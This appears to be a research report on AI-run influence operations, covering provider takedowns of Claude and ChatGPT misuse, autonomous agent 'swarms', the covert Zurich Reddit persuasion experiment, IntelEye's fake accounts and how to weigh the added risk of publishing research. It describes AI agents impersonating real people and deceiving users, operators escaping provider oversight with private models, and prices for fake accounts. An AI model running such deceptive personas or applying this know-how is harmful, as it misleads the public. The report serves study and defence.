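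Meta had not yet seen hostile actors use agents extensively at scale, and it says that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent full automation. This is mostly consistent with the *Times* report, because the officials described one of the first such uses and Meta's statement does not rule out a few early cases.

### What the providers of hosted models found

The provider of a hosted model can see an operator's prompts, plans and code, sometimes before the campaign has posted anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that used its Claude models and that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases show in some detail how operators divide the work between people and software.

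An operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, came closest to using campaign agents. The operation's staff shared an agent platform where each workspace kept long-term memory files with approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without someone directing each session. The operators also had it impersonate a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. This went well beyond bulk writing, but the operation was not autonomous, because a committee approved content and human reviewers passed corrections up to managers. Anthropic could not establish how many real people the network's amplifying accounts reached.

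In Bangladesh, a single operator achieved more automation with a simpler system. A custom program requested fabricated news from Claude in fixed batches, the output was turned into audio and video, and another program scheduled the videos for YouTube. The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Anthropic says the system ran semi-autonomously, with little human oversight. But it scheduled videos at least a month ahead, so it could hardly react to what viewers did. It followed a fixed sequence of steps and had nothing like a group of agents deciding what to do next.

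Commercial operators built larger systems. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to create a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with voter targeting for each of the 222 constituencies, a fake news site and about a thousand fake X accounts. Its dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one official's account, but these figures don't measure how many voters saw the content. They come from the operator's own tools, and the platform also offered fake views; one request was for a million. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 accounts that posted comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles drew little visible response.

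Anthropic rates the reach of most of these campaigns on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which measures how far material travels beyond the accounts an operator controls, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Anthropic put the French and Malaysian operations in Category Two because they used several channels but showed no sign of spreading further. The highest rating, Category Four, went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to write for an outlet that already had listeners. The operation broadcast its material every day on an FM radio station and got local news outlets to carry it.

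OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The company thinks the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), also from OpenAI, describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no engagement.

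Language models have made text easier to produce but have done little to help operators find an audience. This matters when comparing simulations with real operations, because a simulation usually supplies the audience. The simulated users in IO Factory, for example, could not choose whether to take part.

### Whether AI swarms exist yet

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, from October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Schroeder also led the *Science* article warning about swarms, and co-author Olejnik led the work on IO Factory. Both have good reason to take the threat seriously, so their caution deserves some weight. But their assessment is in tension with the claim that agents had already run every stage of several campaigns.

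Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a swarm. The October paper keeps most of the *Science* article's definition, but it also requires the agents to divide tasks among themselves, and it treats every feature as a matter of degree. A thousand accounts that repost messages on a schedule do not qualify, and neither do people who use a language model to manage many accounts. The paper distinguishes four levels of AI use, which this report lists here with its own choice of examples from the cases above.

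| Level | What happens | Closest documented examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | People use models to write, translate or vary messages | The two Chinese campaigns on US technology policy |
| 2. Coordinated personas | Accounts have distinct identities, but people largely direct them | The Burke Institute; the Malaysian platform |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Agents respond to engagement, change messages or targets and coordinate with less supervision | Possibly the campaigns in the *Times*; parts of the operation with the shared agent platform |
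| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves | None |

The officials' description fits somewhere between the second and third levels. Agents opened accounts, posted and coordinated their messages, but this does not establish that they learned from the response and adapted, because a campaign can automate every stage and still follow a fixed script. If this one did, the officials are right about how much of the work agents did, without contradicting the paper's correct claim that nobody has clearly shown a swarm.

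The word "autonomous" is also used in two senses. In the *Times* article, Kyle Chan of Brookings says that open models allow a new level of autonomy because no company can shut down a system that runs on private hardware. That is the operator's independence from a provider, while Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues mean the agents' independence from the operator. An operator who runs a model privately is independent of a provider even if staff approve every post.

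The paper's claim is also limited to swarms that are "fully" autonomous, that operate "at scale", and for which there is "clear" evidence. The claim and the *Times* article could both be right, since crude campaigns known mainly through anonymous officials might not meet any of these conditions.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues write that the use of small open-weight models in coordinated real-world campaigns "remains untested". This is hard to reconcile with officials' statements that operators have built several campaigns on open-weight models. Both could be true if the campaigns used models too large for ordinary hardware. Otherwise, either the paper's claim is out of date or the officials are mistaken, and only technical evidence from the campaigns could show which.

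The paper predicts that operations combining people and models will come before autonomous ones. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts, while models would supply translation and large numbers of varied messages. Most documented cases already look like this. Even the Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 relied on people, some of whom did not know they were helping Russia, according to a summary in the Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

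IO Factory reached a higher level on the ladder than any of these operations is clearly known to have reached. Its manager changed course based on the results, which puts it at least at the third level. But the manager could see how much beliefs had changed, and a real campaign without that information may adapt to the wrong things.

### The campaigns that providers cannot see

An operator's carelessness let OpenAI learn of one large operation that uses open-weight models. OpenAI's February report describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations". These suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

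The status reports also described a much bigger effort to silence critics in China and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and scores of platforms. The operators ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own machines. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics, but much of the evidence for the effort's scale comes from the user's reports, and officials who write progress reports have reasons to make their work look impressive. OpenAI would have known far less if the user had edited the reports with the same local models.

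This case shows a bias in the public record. Providers can report only the misuse they find on their own services, and they can't see the prompts of an operator who runs an open-weight model privately. Platforms can still catch the accounts, but they often can't tell which model wrote the posts. A count of published cases will therefore understate how much of the misuse involves open-weight models rather than hosted ones.

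The bias also affects the evidence on reach. Anthropic says it stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience, so they reached so few people partly because Anthropic closed their accounts. An operator with a private model would not have faced that interruption. The low engagement in providers' reports is good evidence about the campaigns they caught, but it may understate what a campaign can achieve if no provider stops it.

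Two other factors bias the reports in the opposite direction. Anthropic chooses its most notable and novel cases, which probably makes operators look more advanced than they typically are. Companies that sell access to hosted models also have a commercial interest in showing that they can police them, especially compared with downloadable Chinese competitors. Neither factor is a reason to doubt the individual cases, which often come with lists of websites and accounts that others can examine.

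Some operators use hosted models even when they could use open-weight ones. OpenAI says that China's strategy emphasises local open-weight models, but the people behind the two campaigns in its June report used ChatGPT. They had to disguise their location to do so, because OpenAI blocks access from China. OpenAI does not know why they chose ChatGPT. They may have wanted better English or preferred a convenient product. Either reason would mean that hosted models still offered them something in mid-2026 that the free alternatives did not.

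Operators who avoid foreign providers can also be studied through internal documents. The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026) is an opinion article by two researchers, one a professor at Vanderbilt University, whose team spent months studying documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm with ties to the Chinese state. They say GoLaxy built a system that uses AI-generated personas to shape opinion abroad. Such documents can show what a company has designed and hopes to do, but they are a poor guide to how well its system works. The makers of the Malaysian platform advertised it as "military-grade", but Anthropic found no sign that its material spread among real communities.

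### Whether operators have used published research

None of the reports above links an operator to published research on campaign agents. This is only weak evidence that operators ignore such research, because reading a paper leaves no trace in the posts that follow. Investigators would usually notice its use only if an operator copied distinctive code or pasted the paper into a hosted model.

The operators of the Iranian accounts in the *Times* article could not have learned from the published IO Factory, because the accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and Olejnik and colleagues did not publish it until August. The two earlier studies, by Olejnik and by Orlando and colleagues, had been public since 2025, so an operator could have read them. But little of what the documented operators did required either study. They invented people, generated posts and comments in bulk, and scheduled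 them.

Several operators asked a model to write the software they needed. The Malaysian platform's makers built their dashboards with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of the groups in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity across several social networks. Anyone who claims that released simulation code helps an operator therefore has to compare it with what a coding model will produce on request, as well as with what the operator could have written unaided.

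Evidence from hacking suggests that publication can make a difference. Anthropic reports that attackers of every kind it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now use AI agents to carry out intrusions. It adds that free public software such as PentAGI, a framework for running hacking agents, gives anyone who downloads it much of the structure these attacks need. The comparison is limited, however, because PentAGI is a working tool and an influence campaign also needs accounts and an audience, which can't be downloaded.

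## Choosing between a simulation and a live platform

Simulating both a campaign's accounts and its audience is safe, but it limits what researchers can learn. A live test reaches real people, but it deceives them without their consent.

What a team loses by staying inside a simulation depends on what it wants to know. A closed network is enough to study how agents behave, such as whether they stay in character or coordinate without orders, because the agents are real even if the users are not. Studying whether the agents change people's minds requires human participants. Testing whether a platform would catch the accounts requires the platform's own defences, but the accounts don't have to persuade anyone. A team that doesn't separate these questions can easily run a more intrusive test than it needs.

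Researchers at the University of Zurich argued for live tests in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft report of their experiment on Reddit. They point out that most studies of AI persuasion take place in artificial settings, often with paid participants who know they are being observed. It is unclear whether people behave the same way when reading a forum. This is a fair objection to laboratory studies, and it applies even more strongly to simulations that contain no people.

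### IntelEye's thousand accounts

IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to the Jerusalem Post's account of a *New York Times* investigation, it is accused of running roughly 1,000 fake accounts to manipulate political discussion before an Israeli election. Agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, reportedly controlled the accounts and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

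Co-founder Maor Sellek replied that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns" and was doing defensive research, but confirmed much of the factual account. The company bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, though only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success.

Researchers trying not to favour anyone in a test would probably post on both sides. But the Internet Research Agency also worked both sides when it organised a protest and a counter-protest in Houston, so posting on both sides does not distinguish a neutral test from an influence operation.

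Sellek said IntelEye wanted to understand how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and to improve detection. The first aim hardly needed a live platform, because the company could have tested on a closed network whether DeepSeek would run a thousand political personas. Improving detection is a better reason to go live, but only if the company passes its findings to someone who does the detecting. In the remarks the Jerusalem Post quotes, Sellek doesn't name a platform that received the data, an outside reviewer or a published result. These may exist, but without them an outsider has only the company's word that this was research.

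### The Reddit experiment

The Zurich team worked on r/ChangeMyView, the same forum Olejnik took discussions from for the laptop study. People who post an opinion there award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers answered posts through AI-run accounts without telling anyone. The Decoder reports that these accounts posted 1,783 comments in total.

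The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

- **Generic.** The models saw only the post.
- **Personalised.** The models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's earlier posts.
- **Community style.** A version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, wrote the reply.

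The team generated the generic and personalised replies with two hosted models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-style ones 9%. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time, so the researchers claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive. By their calculation, the personalised replies did better than 98% of the forum's experts, meaning frequent commenters who had already earned many deltas.

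The numbers are striking, but the comparison with people is weaker than it looks, partly because the team randomised posts among the three kinds of AI reply, not between AI and human replies. The team also skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts it had answered because they were later deleted. It is unclear from the draft whether the human baseline excludes similar posts. The AI accounts also invented life stories to suit their arguments, which may explain some of their success.

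The comparison between generic and personalised replies was properly randomised, and the difference was about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Profiling users, which caused some of the strongest objections, therefore brought no clear benefit.

The experiment was also less like an influence operation than its live setting suggests. Members of r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them. Most targets of propaganda do not, and they rarely announce that they have changed their minds. The researchers also noted that no user had voiced suspicion that AI wrote the comments, and took this as a hint that AI botnets could blend into online communities. But Reddit's administrators had removed some of the researchers' accounts for breaking the site's terms of service before the experiment was disclosed.

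### The complaint and the decision not to publish

The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators about the experiment in March 2025. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also gave the moderators a list of accounts and a link to their draft.

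The moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), which lists identities the AI had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They objected to the profiling and wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They also said the ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. According to iAfrica, the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

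The moderators asked the university to apologize publicly, conduct an internal review, strengthen its oversight of such experiments and require researchers to get moderators' permission. They also asked it to advise against publishing the paper. The university replied that it had investigated, had formally warned the principal investigator and would coordinate with communities before future experiments. But it considered the risks minimal and the insights important, and concluded that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate.

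Reddit responded more harshly, banning all the accounts and announcing legal demands, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then said the researchers had decided not to publish.

That decision is debatable. The moderators argued that publication would reward the intrusion and encourage others to repeat it. The counterargument is that the harm to users was already done, and withholding the results does not undo it. In practice the decision achieved neither aim very well, because the draft remains online and people still quote its headline figure, but there is no full paper to check it against.

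### Buying fake engagement for harmless posts

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has tested social media platforms regularly since 2019. It buys fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial sellers, directs them at its own posts, and counts how many the platforms remove. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) describe the latest round, from autumn 2025, in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. The team published 126 posts on seven platforms from 28 of its own accounts, and about 30,000 fake accounts delivered the engagement.

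The researchers deliberately keep their posts non-political, which limits the harm if a real person comes across one. They can still learn about political manipulation because the sellers use the same accounts for other customers. By looking at what else those accounts promoted, the team found them amplifying content that praised China's military on several platforms. However, the results may not apply to political campaigns, since platforms might treat a fake political movement differently from fake engagement on a harmless post.

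On average, the platforms removed half of the fake accounts within five weeks, up from 13% in 2024. Removal rates ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on the Russian network VKontakte. These figures reflect real defences, which IO Factory and the Southern California simulation lacked.

In the 2025 round, the team also compared AI-generated posts with manually created ones and automated the posting of one AI persona across platforms. Fake engagement reached the AI-generated posts faster on X and Instagram, but the manual ones faster on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that the last three platforms are better at catching AI-generated manipulation. Delivery times seem weak evidence for this, since they also depend on the seller. One persona posting automatically is also very different from a group of agents that hold conversations and adapt. Cyabra, a company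 that contributed an analysis to the report, found that newer fake accounts join real conversations, and purchased likes are a poor test of whether platforms can catch such accounts.

The centre's method also involves deception, and it puts money into the market it studies. In 2025 the centre added paid advertising, and its adverts received 206,234 views. The team expected these views to come from the platforms' usual delivery of adverts, so real people probably saw AI-generated posts from fake accounts. Some of the centre's money went to sellers it labels as Russian, but the amounts were tiny. Ten of its cryptocurrency payments came to about $230 in total, while one of the Russian-labelled sellers took in an estimated $265,000 over two years.

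### Telling research from an operation

The same five questions bring out the differences between the three cases.

| | IntelEye | University of Zurich | NATO centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was deceived? | People who came across the agents' posts and comments | Forum members who had asked for arguments, and anyone reading along | The platforms, and probably people who saw the adverts |
| On what subject? | Israeli politics before an election | Whatever members raised, with invented identities involving race and sexual abuse | Non-political posts |
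| With whose permission? | The company has named nobody | A university ethics committee, but not Reddit or the moderators | The team contacted the platforms only at the end |
| With what limits? | The company has named none | A researcher checked each comment | Engagement only for the centre's own posts, in small purchases |
| What was disclosed afterwards? | An explanation to journalists who were investigating | The accounts and a draft to the moderators, but no final paper | A public report, and a sample of posts to TikTok |

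Anyone can claim good intentions, so outsiders need evidence they can check to distinguish research from an influence operation. A research team can show that it wrote down its question and plan before it started, that someone outside the team had the power to refuse permission, and that the test had an end date. It can also explain why the question needed a live platform. After the test, it hands over its list of accounts and publishes what it found, including results it didn't like. If a client or a political side gains from the posts themselves, whatever the data show, calling the project research does little to distinguish it from an operation.

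By these standards the NATO tests are clearly research, and so was the Zurich experiment on Reddit, which the team had registered in advance. IntelEye has not yet shown that its project was. But a study can meet most of the standards and still be unacceptable because of what it does to the people it is tested on. The Zurich researchers had a plan, a committee and a disclosure step, and they still had a machine pose as a rape survivor to Reddit users who had come to talk to other people.

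Limiting the subject and the target probably does the most to reduce that harm. If the Zurich team had barred invented identities and kept to less painful topics, it could have run nearly the same experiment with far fewer ethical problems. An election is about the worst subject for a test of campaign agents, because every covert test gives investigators more fake accounts to sort through. Just before Israel's 2026 election, for example, the watchdog FakeReporter exposed a network of invented profiles that had promoted a candidate in a party primary.

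### What ethics boards review

At universities, the usual outside check is an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States. Its job is to protect the people researchers study. The US federal regulations called the Common Rule define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening in their life or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Replying to someone on Reddit to see whether they change their mind is plainly such an interaction.

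Under the US Common Rule, ethics boards can waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform participants afterwards. The rule did not bind the Zurich team, but it is a useful standard for judging their study. The university and the moderators disagreed about whether the risk was minimal. It is also doubtful that the study was impracticable with consent. The researchers could have told users that some comments that month might come from an AI without ruining the study, though identifying which ones did would have ruined it.

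Researchers can also have a board's approval without following its advice. The Zurich committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The researchers did not follow the recommendations, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*. The university was still defending the approval when Retraction Watch first covered the affair in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), but it has since promised stricter review.

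Boards also concentrate on individuals, but no single participant's consent form would cover wider harms. A statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* describes such harms to the marginalised groups whom the AI impersonated, to the forum's value as a place for debate, and to public trust in science.

A pure simulation has no human subjects, so a team can usually run one without ethics review. This holds even when the simulated users resemble real ones. Orlando and colleagues based their ordinary users on real Twitter accounts, but review boards don't normally treat public posts as private information. The exemption is sensible as far as protecting participants goes.

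The main risk of a study that simulates influence operations is that other people might misuse it, and ethics boards are not set up to judge that risk. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among a study's risks. A team can therefore truthfully state that its work involved no human subjects even though nobody outside the team has considered misuse. Unless the team seeks advice earlier, the first outsider to consider it may be a conference reviewer reading the finished paper.

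### What private firms face

A private company generally has no legal duty to consult an ethics board unless it takes government research money or works in a regulated field such as medicine. Some firms set up their own review, but the reviewers work for the company whose plans they assess. The external constraints are mostly the platforms' terms of service and the law, and both tend to apply after the company has acted.

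ynet's *Israel Police warns tech firms against election influence operations* reports that Boaz Balat, the head of the police investigations division, wrote to companies specialising in social media promotion before Israel's 2026 election. He warned that a firm might be legally liable if it helped clients hide their identity or kept providing a service after a substantial suspicion had arisen. The warning signs in his letter include the coordinated use of many fake accounts.

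A description of IntelEye's project would match that sign, although the letter does not name the company and the police stressed that one sign alone proves nothing. ynet mentions no exemption for defensive research. A firm that wants to run such a test around an election would therefore be wise to get legal advice and tell the authorities first, and it should probably not run the test if it is unwilling to tell anyone.

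### Designs between the two

Instead of using artificial users or unwitting ones, researchers can test persuasion on old discussions, which is the least intrusive alternative. The Reddit moderators pointed out that OpenAI had done this with a downloaded copy of their forum. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* likewise describes a simulated version of the community. Readers can judge whether a model's reply is more convincing than a human one, but because the original poster isn't there, the test can't show whether the reply would have changed that person's mind.

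A closed platform with consenting participants is closer to live conditions than a simulation is. Salvi and colleagues (2024) built one for *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, which *Can AI Change Your View?* cites. Participants had short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, and some of the opponents received basic personal details about them. When GPT-4 had those details, its odds of moving people towards its side were about 80% higher than a human opponent's. Without them, its advantage was not statistically significant.

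On Reddit, by contrast, personalisation made almost no difference. This may be because the experiments used different models, or because a model had to guess the Reddit users' details, whereas the debaters had supplied their own. The difference in results gives some support to the Zurich team's view that findings from artificial settings may not carry over to real platforms, but the Reddit result is hard to rely on because its data are unpublished.

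A debate with one opponent also can't test for false consensus, the harm that Schroeder and colleagues worry about most. That would take a small private social network that participants use for several weeks. They would agree beforehand that some accounts might be automated, without knowing which ones, and that the researchers would explain everything at the end. Some groups would share the network with coordinated campaign agents, and others with the same number of agents pushing the same view independently. IO Factory lacks this comparison. A fictitious candidate or an invented local dispute could stand in for real politics.

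People who expect fake accounts will be more suspicious than usual, so such an experiment would probably underestimate the effect on an unsuspecting public. Finding an effect would therefore be more informative than finding none. The bias may also be shrinking, as more people assume that some of what they read online is machine-generated. Money and time are bigger obstacles, because a few hundred people over a few weeks is a small sample for effects that may take months to build up.

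None of these designs tests a platform's defences. A platform could allow such a test by letting researchers run campaign agents on a walled-off copy of its service, with its real detection systems switched on and no ordinary users. This requires the company's help, which may be hard to get. When the NATO centre asked the platforms to discuss its 2025 findings, only TikTok replied. TikTok then removed the fake activity from the sample of posts the centre had shared, but not from the other posts.

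## Estimating what a publication adds for an attacker

Ethics boards don't assess whether operators could misuse a study, so the research team and its reviewers have to. They need to estimate what the publication would let operators do beyond what they can already do with existing resources.

### The marginal-risk method

The usual approach comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper by 25 authors on models with downloadable weights. They borrowed it from threat modelling in computer security. Their central question is how much risk such models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. The method has six steps, which carry over to a publication about campaign agents with little change:

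1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would misuse the publication, how, and with what resources. "Someone could use this for propaganda" is too vague. "A marketing firm adapts the released code to run 500 accounts before an election" is specific enough to examine.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Find out what such operators already do without the publication.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** A technique that platforms already catch adds little, even if it is new to the operator.
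4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Compare what the operator could do with the publication and without it.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They may be able to adapt, sometimes with the same technology.
6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** These include guesses about how fast models will improve and how quickly operators adopt new methods.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that the incomplete analyses did not demonstrate an increase in risk, not that the analyses were wrong.

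The method appeals to people who favour release because it requires evidence of added harm. Several of the authors worked at organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But the comparison can also count against release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people and concluded that open models had added considerable risk.

They also note that the method provides no way to weigh risks against benefits and covers only the kinds of misuse people have already thought of.

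Another weakness is that each paper raises the baseline for later ones. Ten papers that each make a campaign slightly easier can therefore all pass the test, even if their combined effect is large. A reviewer can partly correct for this by also comparing the new paper with what was available a year or two earlier.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarised the six steps within months of their publication. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparing a release with existing tools, but criticises most evaluations for not doing so systematically. It adds that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying the model.

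When Orlando and colleagues tried smaller models in their simulation, the agents often failed to follow the conversation. Anyone can now run the released code with a better model, so the code may become more useful to an operator even if nobody changes it.

### Adding up the risk across operators

The six steps don't produce a number. A crude one is still useful, because it forces the person making the estimate to say which operators they are worried about. It can take the form

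added harm = Σ (N × Δp × H)

where Σ means that the products for each kind of operator are added together. N is the number of operators of that kind who attempt a campaign before they would have learned the same thing elsewhere. Δp is the change that the publication makes to each one's chance of success, and H is the harm a successful campaign does. People who would never have tried without the publication count too, with an earlier chance of zero.

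Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so the values below are invented to illustrate the calculation. The harm of one successful amateur campaign is set at 1.

| Kind of operator | N | Δp | H | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | 20 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Firm for hire | 200 | 0.01 | 100 | 200 |
| Lone amateur | 5,000 | 0.002 | 1 | 10 |

The total is 230, and most of it comes from firms. Suppose the researchers also release a tool that needs no programming skill, and this raises the amateurs' Δp to 0.05. Amateurs then contribute 250 instead of 10, more than any other group, even though N and H are unchanged. A team that can't estimate the total harm can therefore still compare two versions of its publication by asking whose chance of success the extra material would change.

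**State agencies** can do the most harm but probably gain the least from a publication, because they can pay for staff and develop their own designs. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy describe a "Smart Propaganda System" whose AI personas profile their targets and adapt messages in real time. One dossier indicated that it had targeted 117 members of the US Congress. A state with such a contractor doesn't need to get the idea from a paper.

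Even the number of states running influence operations is uncertain. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), a summary of a talk by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, reports that only China and Russia were still launching new operations. The Iranian campaigns of 2026 have made that assessment out of date.

**Influence-for-hire firms** have programmers, clients and a reason to cut costs, so they are the most likely to read a paper and use it. A published design could save them some weeks of trial and error. They could also use the publicity to sell automated campaigns, by showing clients a headline about researchers who had run one, whether or not that campaign persuaded any real people.

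**Lone amateurs** are numerous but usually lack both the skill to build a system from a description and the accounts to run it. A paper alone would help them little, but a working tool could help them a lot. This group matters most to the prediction by Goldstein and colleagues, cited in Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, that generative AI would increase the number of actors.

### What an operator can learn from a publication

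A study can give an operator proof that an approach works, a design, working code, knowledge of how to tune the system, and measured results. Which operators lack each of these varies greatly.

Proof that a method is possible can matter because people then invest in it more readily. IO Factory offered some proof, but the state groups whose agent campaigns Frenkel and colleagues reported already knew that such campaigns were possible. Amateurs may not have known, but they would have learned it from the news a month later.

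A design is only slightly harder to get than a headline. Olejnik and colleagues assembled their ten phases from staged models of influence operations that research centres and companies had already published. Much of the rest of IO Factory's design exists to measure simulated beliefs, which an operator on a real platform can't observe. Operators can also ask a model for help with planning. DiResta opens her October 2026 review with Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. A competent firm could probably develop a comparable design within weeks.

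How much published code helps an attacker depends on what it connects to. Code for a simulation controls accounts on an imitation network, so an operator would have to connect it to real platforms. The reusable part is the software that gives agents their roles, memory and shared plans. A programmer with a coding model could write a basic version of this software in days or weeks. Someone who can't program might need longer, but that delay is shrinking as coding models improve.

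Tuning knowledge is what a team learns by trial and error, such as which models stay in character, which instructions work and what kind of extra training helps. Firms and amateurs both lack much of it, and a coding model can't simply supply it, because somebody has to run the trials. Those trials might take a firm with live accounts months. A published list of settings that worked could save most of that time, even if the paper included no code.

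An operator can use measured results to decide where to spend effort. Orlando and colleagues found that agents that only know who their teammates are coordinate almost as well as agents that plan together. This suggests that an operator could do without a planning system, though it is only a hint because it comes from a simulation. Results from real people are more useful, and even states find them difficult to get. Operators may therefore learn more from a large, careful persuasion experiment than from a simulated campaign, although the experiment looks less alarming.

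### What a fake account costs

The estimate of Δp also depends on what limits operators. If they already have more text than they can use, a better way to write it won't improve their chances much. Prices give some idea of which inputs are scarce, and researchers have recently collected good price data on one of them.

To open an account on most platforms, a user has to enter a code sent to a phone number. Vendors sell access to such numbers in bulk. Researchers at Cambridge tracked the prices for more than 500 platforms over the year to July 2025 and published their analysis in *Science*. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the averages:

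| Where or on what | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| TikTok | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram | $0.10 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post. That fairly describes the price of a verification code, but buying a code does not guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. Accounts also have to survive, and only about half did in the NATO centre's latest test.

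The team also looked at prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Both apps let other users see which country an account's number comes from. The team found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an operator can register an account in one country and use it to target another. The researchers think influence operations are driving the demand on the messaging apps. This is plausible, but the prices don't identify the buyers, and scammers may also be busier before an election.

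An account that already has followers costs much more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) reports median asking prices of $17 on X, $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. Only 40% of the listings showed follower counts, and the medians were about 3,000, 27,000 and 21,000. Dividing the median price by the median follower count gives very roughly $6, $11 and $36 per thousand followers. The same calculation for Facebook gives about 18 cents, which suggests that many of those followers are fake or inactive.

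*Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube channels that change owners and then topics, found 4,641 channels for sale on one marketplace. They had a total of 823 million subscribers and a combined asking price of $160.4 million, or about $195 per thousand subscribers. An earlier study had put the price of inauthentic subscribers at $16.52 per thousand. The gap suggests that buyers pay more for real subscribers, although sellers can ask any price and a few very high asking prices raise the average.

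### Which input is scarce

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates the cost of text using press reports about Russian operations. Staff earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, so each post cost $0.06 to $1.91, with an expected cost of $0.44. A model could write one for $0.0006 to $0.024.

Musser doubted that operators in 2023 would let a model post unsupervised, so most of the analysis assumes that staff check every draft. If checking is α times as fast as writing, and a share p of the drafts is usable, then the model saves money roughly when

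α > 1/p

If staff can check a model's draft four times as fast as they can write a post, the operator saves money once more than one draft in four is usable. The operator still has to pay staff to check drafts, which limits the saving to about 70% even with a highly reliable model. Campaign agents that post without review could remove most of the remaining cost, if the operator accepts their mistakes.

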